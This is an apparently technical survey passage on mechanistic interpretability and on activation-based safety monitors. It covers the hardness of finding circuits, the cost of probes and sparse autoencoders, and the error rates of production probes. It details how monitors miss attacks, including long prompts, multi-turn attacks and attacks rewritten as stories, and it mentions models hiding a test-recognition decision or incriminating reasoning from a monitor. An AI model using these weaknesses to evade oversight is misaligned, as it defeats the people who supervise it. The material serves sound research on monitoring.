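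The theorem applies to nearly all functions in a family, so individual functions can be exceptions. Most million-digit numbers have no description much shorter than a million digits, but 10^999,999 does. Similarly, if a particular network checks pairs that follow a simple rule, a small network and a short explanation could be enough. Nobody knows how regular the computations in language models are, so the bound doesn't determine how many features a given model computes.

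The bound on neurons assumes square matrices, so it does not apply to earlier work by Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni, which computes ANDs with fewer than √(m′ log m′) neurons. Their construction uses overlapping directions only in the middle of the network. Every input and every output has its own coordinate, so the output matrix alone has n × m′ weights, which provide enough bits even when n is small. The bound on bits still holds. A later construction by Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) also puts the inputs in superposition. According to Adler and Shavit, it needs about m′^(2/3) neurons, ignoring logarithms, or 10,000 for a million outputs, which is well above the bound.

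Adler and Shavit also give a construction with about √m′ · log m′ neurons, close to the minimum. Its simplest part assigns each AND a random group of neurons and sends both inputs to that group. Each neuron in the group adds the two inputs, subtracts 1 and replaces negative results with 0, so it outputs 1 if both inputs are on and 0 otherwise. The groups overlap, which causes weak interference. The network removes this interference by averaging over each group and applying a threshold. In later work with Alistarh, they found the same technique in small networks trained in the usual way.

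The construction assumes that at most two inputs are on. Extending it to v active inputs multiplies the resources it needs by about v · 2^v · log m, and v · 2^v alone is about 21 million for v = 20. This increase is a weakness of the construction, and nobody has shown that it is unavoidable.

### Finding the parts that matter

Researchers usually look for a circuit, a subset of a network's parts that produces a particular behaviour, rather than try to describe the whole network. A circuit is sufficient if it gives the same output as the full network when all the other parts are set to zero. It is minimal if no smaller subset of its parts is also sufficient.

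*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) illustrates several kinds of minimality with a toy network that has two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six parts. The network outputs 1 if an odd number of its parts are 1. Part 1 copies x₂, parts 2 and 3 both copy x₁, parts 4 and 5 are both 1 when x₁ and x₂ differ, and part 6 is always 0. The duplicates cancel, so the network outputs x₂. All the circuits below also output x₂ (the last row is a variation on the paper's example).

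| Parts kept | What happens when parts are removed | Kind of circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing is left | Minimum: no sufficient circuit is smaller |
| 2, 4 | Removing either or both breaks it | Minimal |
| 1, 2, 3 | Removing any one breaks it, but removing 2 and 3 together does not | Locally minimal |
| All six | Removing 1 breaks it, but removing 6 does not | Quasi-minimal |

The first two circuits share no parts, yet each fully accounts for the output. A researcher who finds one has a correct explanation of how the network could get its answer, but may not know that the other exists.

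Trying every subset soon becomes impossible, since even 72 parts have about 5 × 10²¹ subsets. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) shows that there is probably no fast alternative for many questions about circuits. Its results are for multilayer perceptrons, with each neuron treated as a separate part.

| Question | For one given input | For all inputs |
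|---|---|---|
| Is there a sufficient circuit with at most u neurons? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is there a minimal one with at most u neurons? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Which u or fewer neurons change the output when removed? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Which k or fewer neurons overlap with every sufficient circuit? | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| How many sufficient circuits of bounded size are there? | #P-complete | #P-hard |
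| Find a quasi-minimal circuit of any size | Fast | Open |
| Which neurons respond to one set of inputs and not another? | Fast | Open |

"Fast" means the time grows as a polynomial in the size of the network. For an NP-complete question, a computer can quickly check a proposed answer, but no known method always finds one quickly, and none exists unless P = NP, which few computer scientists expect. A Σ₂ᵖ-complete question is probably harder still, because even checking an answer is difficult. To check a proposed circuit, a computer has to make sure that the circuit agrees with the network on every possible input. Counting problems in the class #P are at least as hard as the corresponding yes/no questions.

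The difficulty remains in shallower networks, and accepting a nearly smallest circuit doesn't help much. For the smallest sufficient circuit, Adolfi and colleagues rule out fast methods that always come within a fixed number of neurons of the optimum, or within any chosen percentage of it. They also rule out three kinds of probabilistic method, including those that give the right answer with high probability. These results alone don't exclude a fast method that always finds a circuit at most, say, ten times the smallest possible size.

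Explaining a network's output can be computationally hard even when the network is shallow. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) asked a related question about inputs, which is how to find the smallest set of input values that fixes the output whatever the others are. For a single perceptron, which compares one weighted sum with a threshold, one can rank the inputs by importance and test the top k. For multilayer perceptrons the question is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, and Adolfi and colleagues prove that a version of it is NP-hard with only one hidden layer.

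Binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit quickly. The full network gives the right output and the empty one does not, so if neurons are removed one by one, in any order, at least one removal must break the behaviour. Testing the halfway point identifies a half that contains such a removal. Each further test halves the range again, so a million neurons take about 20 tests. The resulting circuit is sufficient and contains at least one neuron known to be necessary, but hundreds of thousands of its other neurons may be unnecessary.

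Adolfi and colleagues think this explains the mixed record of automatic circuit discovery. A widely used method from 2023 tests components one at a time and removes those that have little effect on behaviour. Because it runs in polynomial time, it is unlikely to solve the hard problems in general, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. Such a circuit can look convincing on the examples used to find it but fail on others.

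Worst-case hardness doesn't show that any particular trained network is hard to analyse. The proofs build special networks that encode difficult puzzles, and training might produce networks with structure that makes them much easier to analyse. Programs for satisfiability, the classic NP-complete problem, solve many large practical cases, and the NP-complete questions in the table can be translated into satisfiability problems. Adolfi and colleagues believe the experimental evidence so far is against trained networks having such structure, but that evidence comes from particular search methods, and better ones might do well on the same networks. Under cryptographic assumptions, a network can have properties that no efficient inspection can detect.

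### Circuits with guarantees

Hadad and colleagues looked for circuits that provably agree with the network on a whole region of inputs. Their method feeds the same input to the network and a copy of the candidate circuit. A verification program computes bounds on the difference between their outputs that hold for every image in small neighbourhoods around three test images. The search considers each part once and removes it if the guarantee still holds without it. For comparison, they ran the same search but checked agreement only on sampled inputs.

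| Network's task | Parts | Time with samples | Time with proof | Average size, samples → proof | Sample-based circuits that held across the region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 0.3 s | 612 s | 12.6 → 15.8 | 19% |
| Everyday objects | 72 filters | 0.2 s | 2,971 s | 16.5 → 19.2 | 47% |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 0.1 s | 991 s | 28.9 → 29.6 | 28% |
| Aircraft taxiing | 8 filters | 0.01 s | 180 s | 5.8 → 6.8 | 10% |

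Most circuits that passed the sampled tests failed on some nearby input, and adding a few parts fixed this. Circuits that researchers find by setting the rest of the network to zero or to its average values also often fail when the rest of the network takes other values it could really have. Only 33–63% of them passed such a test.

The team could also sometimes prove that a circuit was as small as possible. If removing a group of parts always breaks the behaviour, every working circuit must contain at least one part from that group. The size of the smallest set that includes a part from every known group is then a lower limit on the circuit's size. In some runs on the digit network, the circuit they found matched this limit. The argument relies on a condition that ensures adding parts never breaks a working circuit. The toy network violates this condition, because part 1 works alone but fails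 together with part 2.

The digit network has 10,479 parameters, and its guaranteed circuits contain about half of its neurons, so the explanation isn't much simpler than the network. Each check took around 20 seconds. At that speed, checking a million neurons once each would take about 230 days, and each check would take longer on a larger network. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that proof-based methods still work only on small models.

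Text raises a further problem, because there is no continuous path from one word to another. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) certifies statements about a transformer's attention over a bounded set of perturbations around one input, for example that the positions with the most attention stay the same. Such a guarantee covers small numerical changes, but a paraphrase may lie far outside that set. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) instead designs small transformer circuits that a solver can check, after attempts to find checkable circuits in trained models had failed.

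### When any algorithm fits

An explanation can also be an algorithm. For example, a model should complete "Juana and Kristi found a mango, and Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". One possible algorithm determines whether the giver was named first or second, stores the answer as one bit, and then outputs the other name.

To test whether a network works this way, researchers look for a part of its internal state that plays the role of the bit. They run the network on one sentence, copy that part into a run on another sentence, and see whether the answer changes as the algorithm predicts. The share of correct predictions is the interchange intervention accuracy. If the prediction is correct for every swap, researchers call the algorithm a causal abstraction of the network. Swaps give stronger evidence than a probe because they change the state.

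The bit may be spread over many neurons, so the researchers first transform the activation with a reversible map, swap some of the transformed coordinates and transform the result back. Usually the map is linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if it can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task fits every network that solves the task. Their theorem assumes that

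- the possible inputs can be listed, as texts can
- different inputs give different states at every layer
- every layer has states that lead to each possible output
- the network has enough neurons in the right order to match the algorithm's steps
- the network gives the right answers.

The map can then carry out the algorithm itself. Since each input has its own state, the map can in effect look up the input, compute the bit and put it in the chosen coordinates. After the swap, it can output any state that produces the required output. Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem that different prompts almost always give different states makes the second assumption plausible. So the property that makes a prompt recoverable from its activations also lets the map pass this kind of test whether or not the network uses the algorithm.

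This happens in practice, even in networks that can't do the task. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. A flexible map reached 100% accuracy on the names task in models with random weights. It also fitted the algorithm, less accurately, to the two smallest trained models, which never learned the task. Linear maps on the largest model became more accurate as the model learned the task, and approached 100% accuracy only at the end of training.

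The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from a limited number of examples. In a small network that compares pairs of vectors, one of the three algorithms scored near 50% with every type of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to a map that was too simple. In the names task, by contrast, the high scores were on examples that were not used to train the map.

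Requiring a linear map avoids the problem but assumes that the network represents the relevant variables linearly, which is not always true. Researchers have no agreed way to decide how much complexity to allow. A practical check is to fit the same kind of map to a network with random weights. If the map scores as well there, its score on the trained network is weak evidence of what that network learned.

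### What circuit tracing achieves

For large language models, the most ambitious current method is circuit tracing, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2025. It produces a graph of how features influence one another on a single prompt. It uses transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to reproduce an MLP's output from its input. A per-layer transcoder imitates one MLP, and a cross-layer transcoder can also write directly to later layers.

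After replacing the MLPs with transcoders, the researchers freeze the attention patterns and other nonlinear parts at the values they have on the prompt. What remains is linear, so they can calculate how much each feature contributes to another. With source feature s and target feature t, the contribution is

(value of s) × (effect of one unit of s on the input to t)

If s has the value 3 and each unit of s adds 0.4 to the input of t, the edge from s to t has weight 1.2. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the method to a model with about 4 billion parameters. In that work, human experts still work out the final circuit from the graph.

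Like SAEs, transcoders leave a residual, which the method adds back as error terms. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that the replacement then behaves exactly like the original model, but only on the given prompt, because the error terms are specific to it. The match is therefore no evidence that the explanation is right, or that the replacement would match the model on a slightly different prompt. Because the method also freezes the attention patterns, the graph can show that information moved from "river" to "bank" but not why the model attended to "river".

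A better measure is how much of the influence from input to output avoids the error terms. In the Anthropic team's tests, 61% of paths, weighted by strength, avoided them with cross-layer transcoders, compared with 37% with per-layer ones. Part of the difference may come from the shorter paths in cross-layer transcoders. If 90% of the influence at each step comes from features, a five-step path avoids errors 59% of the time and a ten-step path only 35%. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses a stricter score that counts only influence through features the method has placed in a named group.

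The 61% doesn't measure how much of the computation people understand, because a path can avoid every error term and still run through features that people can't interpret, or that the transcoder uses differently from the original MLP. The Anthropic researchers reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They were judging their own explanations, but that figure is probably closer than the 61% to what a user of the method would experience.

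### How much can happen between two tokens

Even if nobody can explain what a model computes in a single pass, the pass can contain only a limited chain of reasoning. A standard transformer can use the result of one pass as the starting point for another full pass only through the token it has just written. Many models write out their intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A long enough argument must therefore leave some trace in the text.

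*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures how many steps in a row a computation can take between points that a person can read, such as tokens. The paper breaks the computation into simple operations with at most two inputs, such as one addition or one multiplication. The opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of these operations between readable points, in the shallowest network of operations that computes the same function. The size of that network has to be limited, because a huge table of all possible answers would be very shallow.

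Operations that can run at the same time count as one step. Adding four numbers takes two rounds, because two pairs can be added at once, and adding 8,192 numbers takes 13 rounds. In a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons and one output, the first hidden layer takes 2 sequential operations, the second takes 4 and the output takes 3, or 9 in total.

Nobody can find the shallowest equivalent of a large model, but any known way of computing it gives an upper bound. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the bounds range from 4,490 for the version with 1 billion parameters to 11,662 for the one with 27 billion. The formula for the larger one is

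11,322 + 20 · log₂ T

where T is the number of tokens, so doubling the length of the text adds only 20 operations.

The chain can be much longer in a recurrent network, which passes hidden information directly from one position to the next, because the chain can grow with the length of the text. With 80 layers, width 8,192 and 100,000 tokens, the growth formulas give a chain length of about 2,400 for a transformer and 1.3 million for a recurrent network, leaving out constant factors.

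The result also depends on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, revises its text over several rounds. According to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), the upper bound on its depth is 1.1 times that of the corresponding ordinary Gemma model if people can interpret what passes between rounds, and 28.6 times if they can't.

*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover et al., 2026) proposes a fixed rule for deciding which points in a computation count as readable. A point counts only if the model learned to produce human-understandable output there, nobody later added new kinds of output such as raw activations, and the model still treats the output as the same kind of data. By this standard, the depth of models with public weights has grown slowly in recent years. There is less evidence for closed models, but the paper cites a statement by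 OpenAI's chief scientist that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including one called Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

A low depth makes the written reasoning more useful to a monitor, but that reasoning can still be misleading. Sheffield and colleagues' rule counts a chain of thought as readable even if further training has made it illegible. Thousands of sequential operations are also more than enough for a short hidden decision, such as recognising a test and behaving differently, and a monitor would have to detect this in the activations.

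## Keeping pace: the computing cost of decoding at every step

A model that writes 50 tokens a second spends 20 milliseconds on each one. A monitor that reads every step has to work at the same rate, and its decoder mostly determines whether it can.

### Counting operations

Take a dense model, meaning one that uses all its weights for every token, with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers of width 8,192. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so a token costs about 140 billion operations. (Attention adds about 2.6 million for each earlier token, or 19% more after 10,000 tokens. Leaving this out makes a monitor look slightly more expensive by comparison.)

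A linear probe multiplies 8,192 numbers by 8,192 weights and adds up the products, which takes about 16,000 operations. The encoder of an SAE with a million latents does this a million times. In each iteration, a sparse solver typically multiplies its current estimate by the dictionary to compute the activation that estimate would produce, then multiplies the error by the transposed dictionary to correct the estimate. One iteration therefore takes as much computation as two encoder passes.

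| Decoder | Operations per token | Compared with the model's forward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, one layer | 16,384 | 0.00001% |
| Linear probe, all 80 layers | 1.3 million | 0.0009% |
| SAE encoder, 1 million latents, one layer | 16.4 billion | 12% |
| SAE encoders, 1 million latents each, 80 layers | 1.3 trillion | 9.4 times |
| Sparse solver, 100 iterations, one layer | 3.3 trillion | 23 times |
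| Sparse solver, 100 iterations, 80 layers | 262 trillion | 1,900 times |

Decoding by sparse optimisation can separate features at a much smaller width than a single linear map needs in the worst case, but it is harder to run in real time.

A monitor that looks for a few named properties avoids most of this computation, because about 85,000 separate linear probes at one layer together take only 1% as much computation as the forward pass. A JumpReLU SAE allows the same saving, because its latents have separate thresholds and a monitor can compute only the hundred it needs. With a TopK SAE, the monitor has to compute all million latents to find the largest.

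### Memory traffic and waiting time

Operation counts leave out the time spent moving data. At two bytes per weight, the model takes up 140 GB and the one-layer encoder 16 GB, and the GPUs have to read both from memory at every step. Operators usually generate text for many conversations at once, so each read of the weights serves all of them. With few conversations, the GPUs spend most of their time reading weights, and with many they spend most of it on arithmetic. The encoder adds about 12% to the time per step in either case, because it does the same amount of arithmetic per weight as the model. But encoders for all 80 layers would take up 1.3 TB of memory.

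A solver must also run its iterations in sequence, because each one depends on the result of the previous one. Eight GPUs that together read 24 TB a second can read the whole model in 6 milliseconds and the encoder in 0.7. On the same GPUs, a solver that reads the dictionary once per iteration takes at least 68 milliseconds for a hundred iterations, and the model writes three more tokens in that time. With enough separate hardware, the solver could still keep up on average, but its readings would always arrive a few tokens late. An operator would then have to delay the text or let the user see it before the reading arrives.

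A small probe on layer 40 can finish before the model has selected the token. The probe's arithmetic rarely accounts for most of the time. Server tests by Wei and colleagues suggest that starting the GPU operation and copying the data can take longer.

### Cheaper ways to decode

These figures measure the work done by known algorithms. The only obvious lower bound is the work of reading all 8,192 numbers in the activation, and the hundred-iteration solver does about 400 million times that much. The width theorems don't determine where the true minimum lies between the two.

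If the solver's current estimate has 300 nonzero values, it needs only 300 columns of the dictionary to compute the resulting activation, which nearly halves the computation per iteration. Matching pursuit can save far more computation. Subtracting latent j from the activation changes the reading of latent i by the value of j times the overlap wᵢ·wⱼ. If the monitor stores all the overlaps in advance, each later step takes about 2 million operations instead of 16 billion, and 32 steps take hardly more computation than one encoder pass. However, a table of a million by a million overlaps takes up 2 TB.

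The solver can also stop early. In Vompa's tests on CLIP, four iterations of hard thresholding did nearly as well as sixteen. On the 70-billion-parameter model, a first pass and four corrections would take roughly 0.6 forward passes per layer. A network can also learn to imitate the solver. Gregor and LeCun trained one on small image patches in 2010, and it needed about a tenth of the computation for the same error. Switch SAEs, which Mudide and colleagues introduced in 2024, divide the dictionary into smaller ones and use a router to pick one for each activation. With 64 parts, the encoder does about 1/64 of the computation, though the same feature may appear in several parts. These learned shortcuts lack the recovery guarantee that makes sparse optimisation attractive.

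### Layers, tokens and smoothing

In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues trained a linear probe on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to detect exchanges about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best version read every layer and missed about 1.4% of the attacks in their test set. Versions that read fewer layers missed more. The researchers estimated that such a probe needs 377,000 operations per token for a model with 46 layers of width 4,096. A separate language model with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

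A probe uses so little compute that running it on only a sample of tokens saves almost nothing. Sampling saves more with an SAE. Running the one-layer encoder on one token in 16 reduces its compute from 12% to 0.7% of the forward pass. A better option is to run a probe on every token and use its output to select which tokens the SAE decodes. If 1% of tokens were selected, even SAEs at all 80 layers would use only 9% as much compute as the forward pass.

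Reading more layers also means handling more data during training. Google DeepMind's researchers, whose probes read a single layer, recommend saving the activations to disk to try out new probe designs quickly. Cunningham and colleagues instead reran the language model each time they trained a probe, because saving every layer would have multiplied the storage needed.

A probe that reads every token also gets many chances to misfire. If it reacted to a random 1% of tokens, it would react at least once in 99% of 500-token answers. Cunningham and colleagues therefore averaged the readings over 16 tokens during training. In use, they replaced this with a running average,

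sₜ = α · (reading at step t) + (1 − α) · sₜ₋₁

where α sets how much the newest token counts. The monitor has to remember only one number per conversation.

They also changed the training loss, because their labels applied to whole exchanges. Two exchanges can begin with the same harmless sentences even if only one later turns harmful, so an ordinary loss pushes the probe towards 50% on the shared opening. Their loss gives most of the weight to the tokens that the probe rates as most harmful, so the probe can rate the opening as harmless with little penalty. A confident false alarm in a harmless exchange gets a large weight, which suits a monitor that stops the answer at the first alarm.

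### What a two-stage monitor costs

A cheap probe can watch all the traffic and pass doubtful cases to a language model. If the probe costs c₁ per token, the language model costs c₂, and the probe passes on a share p of the traffic, then

average cost = c₁ + p · c₂

Take the all-layer probe at 1.3 million operations and a second stage with 8 billion parameters, which needs 16 billion operations per token. Used on everything, the second stage would add 11% to the cost of the 70-billion-parameter model. With p = 5%, the average is

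0.0013 + 0.05 × 16 ≈ 0.8 billion operations

or 0.6% of the forward pass. The probe accounts for less than 1% of that, so nearly all the cost depends on p.

The formula needs the share of tokens sent to the second stage, which can differ from the share of conversations. The second stage has to read a flagged conversation from the beginning, and if flagged conversations are three times as long as average, it needs three times as much computation. The formula also gives only an average, so an operator needs spare capacity for moments when many doubtful cases arrive together.

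Anthropic's published figures fit the formula well. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the company's first system, which used language models to check prompts and answers and added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the protected model. Cunningham and colleagues compare later designs with an updated system of that type, whose computation they set at 100.

| Design | Relative cost | Share of real traffic refused |
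|---|---|---|
| Separate language models for prompt and answer | 100 | 0.073% |
| One language model that reads both together | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small language model, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a language model | 3.5 | 0.050% |

In the third design, the larger model read about 10% of the traffic and accounted for 23% of the computation, or 6.4 units. In a month-long trial on conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe in the last design sent 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage. Reading that much traffic would take the same larger model 3.5 units, which equals the published total for that design. If the old system still added 23.7% to the computation, the new one adds about 0.8%.

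The final score is a weighted average of the probe's score and the second stage's, with 55% of the weight on the probe. On attack attempts, the probe's scores were less correlated with a language model's than two language models' scores were with each other, so averaging a probe with a language model cancels more of the errors than averaging two language models. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports a similar benefit across a range of computing budgets, even when the second stage was a language model that did worse on its own than the probe.

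But the second stage can only correct what reaches it, so a cascade would repeat any confident errors the probes made. In that work, the probes sometimes gave high-stakes prompts lower scores because of humour or ethical-sounding language, as in prompts that advocated "responsible money laundering".

### The Gemini probes

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, is the most detailed public account of probes built for a commercial service. The probes were meant to detect prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. Legitimate security work often looks much the same, and the monitor must almost never block ordinary users. The team trained the probes on about 3,200 examples, nearly all of them short, and tested them on different types of prompt, some of which contained close to a million tokens, mostly computer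 code.

All the probes read one layer from the middle of the model and give each token a score. They differ mainly in how they combine the scores. The simplest takes the mean, which dilutes a short request in a long text. Suppose each token in a 50-token request for an attack scores 4 and each harmless token scores −1. The mean is 1.5 when the request is surrounded by 50 harmless tokens, but falls to −0.9997 when it is surrounded by 900,000.

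Taking the maximum avoids dilution but picks up large random errors. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the largest of 100 is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and the largest of 900,000 is about 4.8 above. A threshold that suits short prompts will then be far too low for long ones.

An attention probe takes a weighted average and learns which tokens deserve weight. This doesn't require going back over the text for each new token. If token t has the score vₜ and the weight exp(aₜ), the monitor keeps two running sums,

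Nₜ = Nₜ₋₁ + exp(aₜ) · vₜ

Dₜ = Dₜ₋₁ + exp(aₜ)

and its reading is Nₜ/Dₜ. The probe that the team selected for further tests combines these ideas. It computes a weighted average within every window of ten tokens and takes the highest one. For comparison, the team let AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, search through about 2,500 designs. It arrived at a relative of the maximum.

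| Monitor | False alarms, ordinary short prompts | False alarms, long prompts | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 0.2% | 16.0% | 13.4% | 2.21% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% | 2.38% |
| AlphaEvolve probe | 0.1% | 1.7% | 9.7% | 4.8% | 2.53% |
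| Selected probe | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 3.53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.7% | 0.2% | 11.4% | 55.4% | 3.71% |
| Mean linear probe | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 6.18% |
| Maximum, 20 sets of scores | 1.1% | 82.1% | 9.5% | 0.0% | 38.14% |

The mean linear probe performs tolerably on short attacks but misses 99% of long ones. The ordinary attention probe fails almost as badly, and the smallest language model also does poorly, though less so. Training on long prompts fixes this, but it took 22 times as much computation. At width 8,192, one layer's activations for a million-token prompt would take up 16 GB. The selected probe gets most of the benefit when trained only on short examples.

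The weighted error counts false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily, because real attacks are rare. Kramár and colleagues give the weights as 50 for those false alarms, 5 for misses and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions, but the published totals match a weight of 2 for misses. With a weight of 5, Flash would score about 3.1% and the selected probe about 4.2%, widening the gap. They also write that one of their probes, a variant of the selected one, outperforms all the language models. That probe scored 2.50%, but Flash has the lowest error in their results. The results do support the claim that a good probe comes fairly close to Flash at less than 1/10,000 of the cost.

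A cascade, in which the probe decides cases with very high or low scores and Flash decides the rest, does slightly better than either alone. Kramár and colleagues report a lower error than for Flash alone with roughly 1/50 of the compute, which by the compute formula means that about 2% of the prompts go to Flash. For the setting with the lowest error, they give this share as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. The uncertainty ranges of most settings overlap, so the exact ranking means little.

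Some attacks remain hard for every method to detect. The selected probe missed 26% of attacks that built up over several turns of conversation, and Flash missed 14%. When another model rewrote attacks as stories, the probe missed 42% and Flash 21%. The tests covered only prompts, so they don't show how well a probe would detect trouble partway through an answer. Kramár and colleagues write that their findings informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini, but all of these error rates come from test sets.

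### Monitors in use at other laboratories

OpenAI also uses activation monitors. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes new activation classifiers for sensitive subjects on two of its models, Sol and Terra, which can stop an unsafe answer while the model is writing it. According to NeuralTrust, an AI security company, the classifier pauses the text while a separate check determines whether to block it or let it continue. If so, the monitor has two stages and holds back text only in doubtful cases. In a later account of its preparations for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI lists these classifiers among the changes that made its safeguards against cyber abuse more robust.

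Fortune's *Anthropic's newest model excels at finding security vulnerabilities, but raises cybersecurity risks* reports that Anthropic introduced probes with Claude Opus 4.6 to flag possible misuse in real time. Probes also monitor three categories of cyber use in Claude Mythos Preview, a later model released only to vetted partners, according to *Section 3*, an outside summary of part of that model's system card.

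These monitors mostly look for misuse by people. To detect a model that oversteps its instructions, OpenAI relies more on text. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the company monitors all use of the model with tools, "with significant compute cost". The monitoring system is based on OpenAI's internal one, which reads everything the model does, including its chain of thought. The card also reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in that chain of thought. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reports that, at the launch, OpenAI named activation monitoring as one idea it might integrate to strengthen its oversight.

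A probe may stop working if a laboratory also uses it to train the model. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, studied this at Goodfire, an interpretability company, in models with up to 32 billion parameters. They did not measure how much computation live monitoring needs. They found that an unwanted concept can move to a different direction, disappear from the layer, or survive in a form that no linear probe can read. In most settings, a linear probe refitted after training recovered the concept. The original probe stayed largely reliable if training used its score only as a reward and did not directly adjust the activations to lower it.

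Refitting a linear probe takes new labelled examples but doesn't increase the computation needed to run it. If the concept is no longer encoded linearly, a monitor can sometimes still read it from products of pairs of coordinates, as in the earlier two-bit example. Using all the pairs at width 8,192 takes about 134 million operations per token, only 0.1% of the forward pass. But this kind of probe has about 34 million weights to fit, compared with 8,192 for a linear probe, so it is likely to be limited by a shortage of labelled data long before it is limited by computing power.

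## Raising an alarm: error rates, rare events and delay

However a monitor decodes an activation, it needs a rule for when to raise an alarm. Suppose its reading of an exchange can take four levels, with these probabilities:

| Reading | Harmless exchanges | Harmful exchanges | Ratio, harmful to harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 10% | 0.125 |
| Medium | 15% | 20% | 1.33 |
| High | 4% | 30% | 7.5 |
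| Very high | 1% | 40% | 40 |

An alarm that triggers only at "very high" catches 40% of harmful exchanges, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Triggering at "high" as well raises these figures to 70% and 5%, and adding "medium" raises them to 90% and 20%. The trade-off comes from the overlap between the two columns, so a better rule can't remove it.

### The limit for a single reading

Let p₀(h) and p₁(h) be the probabilities of state h in harmless and harmful exchanges, and let A be the set of states that trigger an alarm. Then

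detection rate − false-positive rate = Σ (p₁(h) − p₀(h)), over the states in A

This sum is largest when A contains exactly the states with p₁ > p₀. Its value is then the total variation distance between the two distributions,

TV = ½ Σ |p₁(h) − p₀(h)|, over all states

which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. In the table it is 0.05 + 0.26 + 0.39 = 0.70, so no rule can have a detection rate more than 70 percentage points above its false-positive rate. Processing the reading further doesn't help, and neither does tossing a coin in doubtful cases.

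At low false-positive rates this limit is too generous. At 1% it allows a detection rate of 71%, while the best rule in the table reaches 40%. The exact optimum comes from the likelihood-ratio test, which raises an alarm whenever

p₁(h) / p₀(h) > c

The threshold c sets the false-positive rate. The likelihood-ratio test maximizes (detection rate) − c · (false-positive rate), because each state h in A adds p₁(h) − c · p₀(h) to this quantity and the test includes exactly the states that add a positive amount. Any other rule with no more false positives therefore can't have a higher detection rate, as Neyman and Pearson proved in 1933. A linear probe trained on labelled examples in the usual way estimates the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, up to a constant, as well as its linear form allows.

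For a complete activation, the total variation limit often rules out nothing. If every text is either harmful or harmless, the two populations have no texts in common. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different prompts almost always produce different states, so the populations have no states in common either, and their total variation distance is 1. The limit matters once a probe has reduced the activation to a single score, and it also matters for predictions. If a state leads to a harmful continuation 30% of the time because the model picks its tokens at random, no reading of that state can determine whether the continuation will be harmful.

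### A hundred harmful exchanges in ten million

Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful, and its monitor detects 90% of these at a false-positive rate of 1%. That gives

0.9 × 100 = 90 true alarms

0.01 × 9,999,900 ≈ 100,000 false alarms

and only about one alarm in 1,100 is true. For even odds, there can be only 90 false alarms, which means a false-positive rate of 90 / 9,999,900, or about 0.0009%.

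The same calculation in terms of odds shows what a monitor has to achieve:

odds that an alarm is true = (harmful / harmless exchanges) × (detection rate / false-positive rate)

The first factor is about 1/100,000, so the second has to be about 100,000, but for this monitor it is only 90. If readings follow normal distributions with equal spread, a 1% false-positive rate with 90% detection requires the two averages to be 3.6 standard deviations apart. Reducing the false-positive rate to 0.0009% with the same detection rate requires 5.6 standard deviations. If interference between features produced a reading like the harmful feature's in one of every 110,000 harmless exchanges, it would alone account for that 0.0009%.

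Whether 100,000 false alarms are too many depends on what an alarm does. If it blocks the answer, 100,000 harmless requests fail. If it sends the exchange to a second check, 1% of the traffic needs more computation, and the second check needs a ratio of about 1,100 on exchanges that already look suspicious. On the same traffic, the 0.05% refusal rate of Cunningham and colleagues' two-stage monitor would mean 5,000 refusals, and the selected Gemini probe's 0.7% false-alarm rate on ordinary short prompts would mean 70,000 false alarms.

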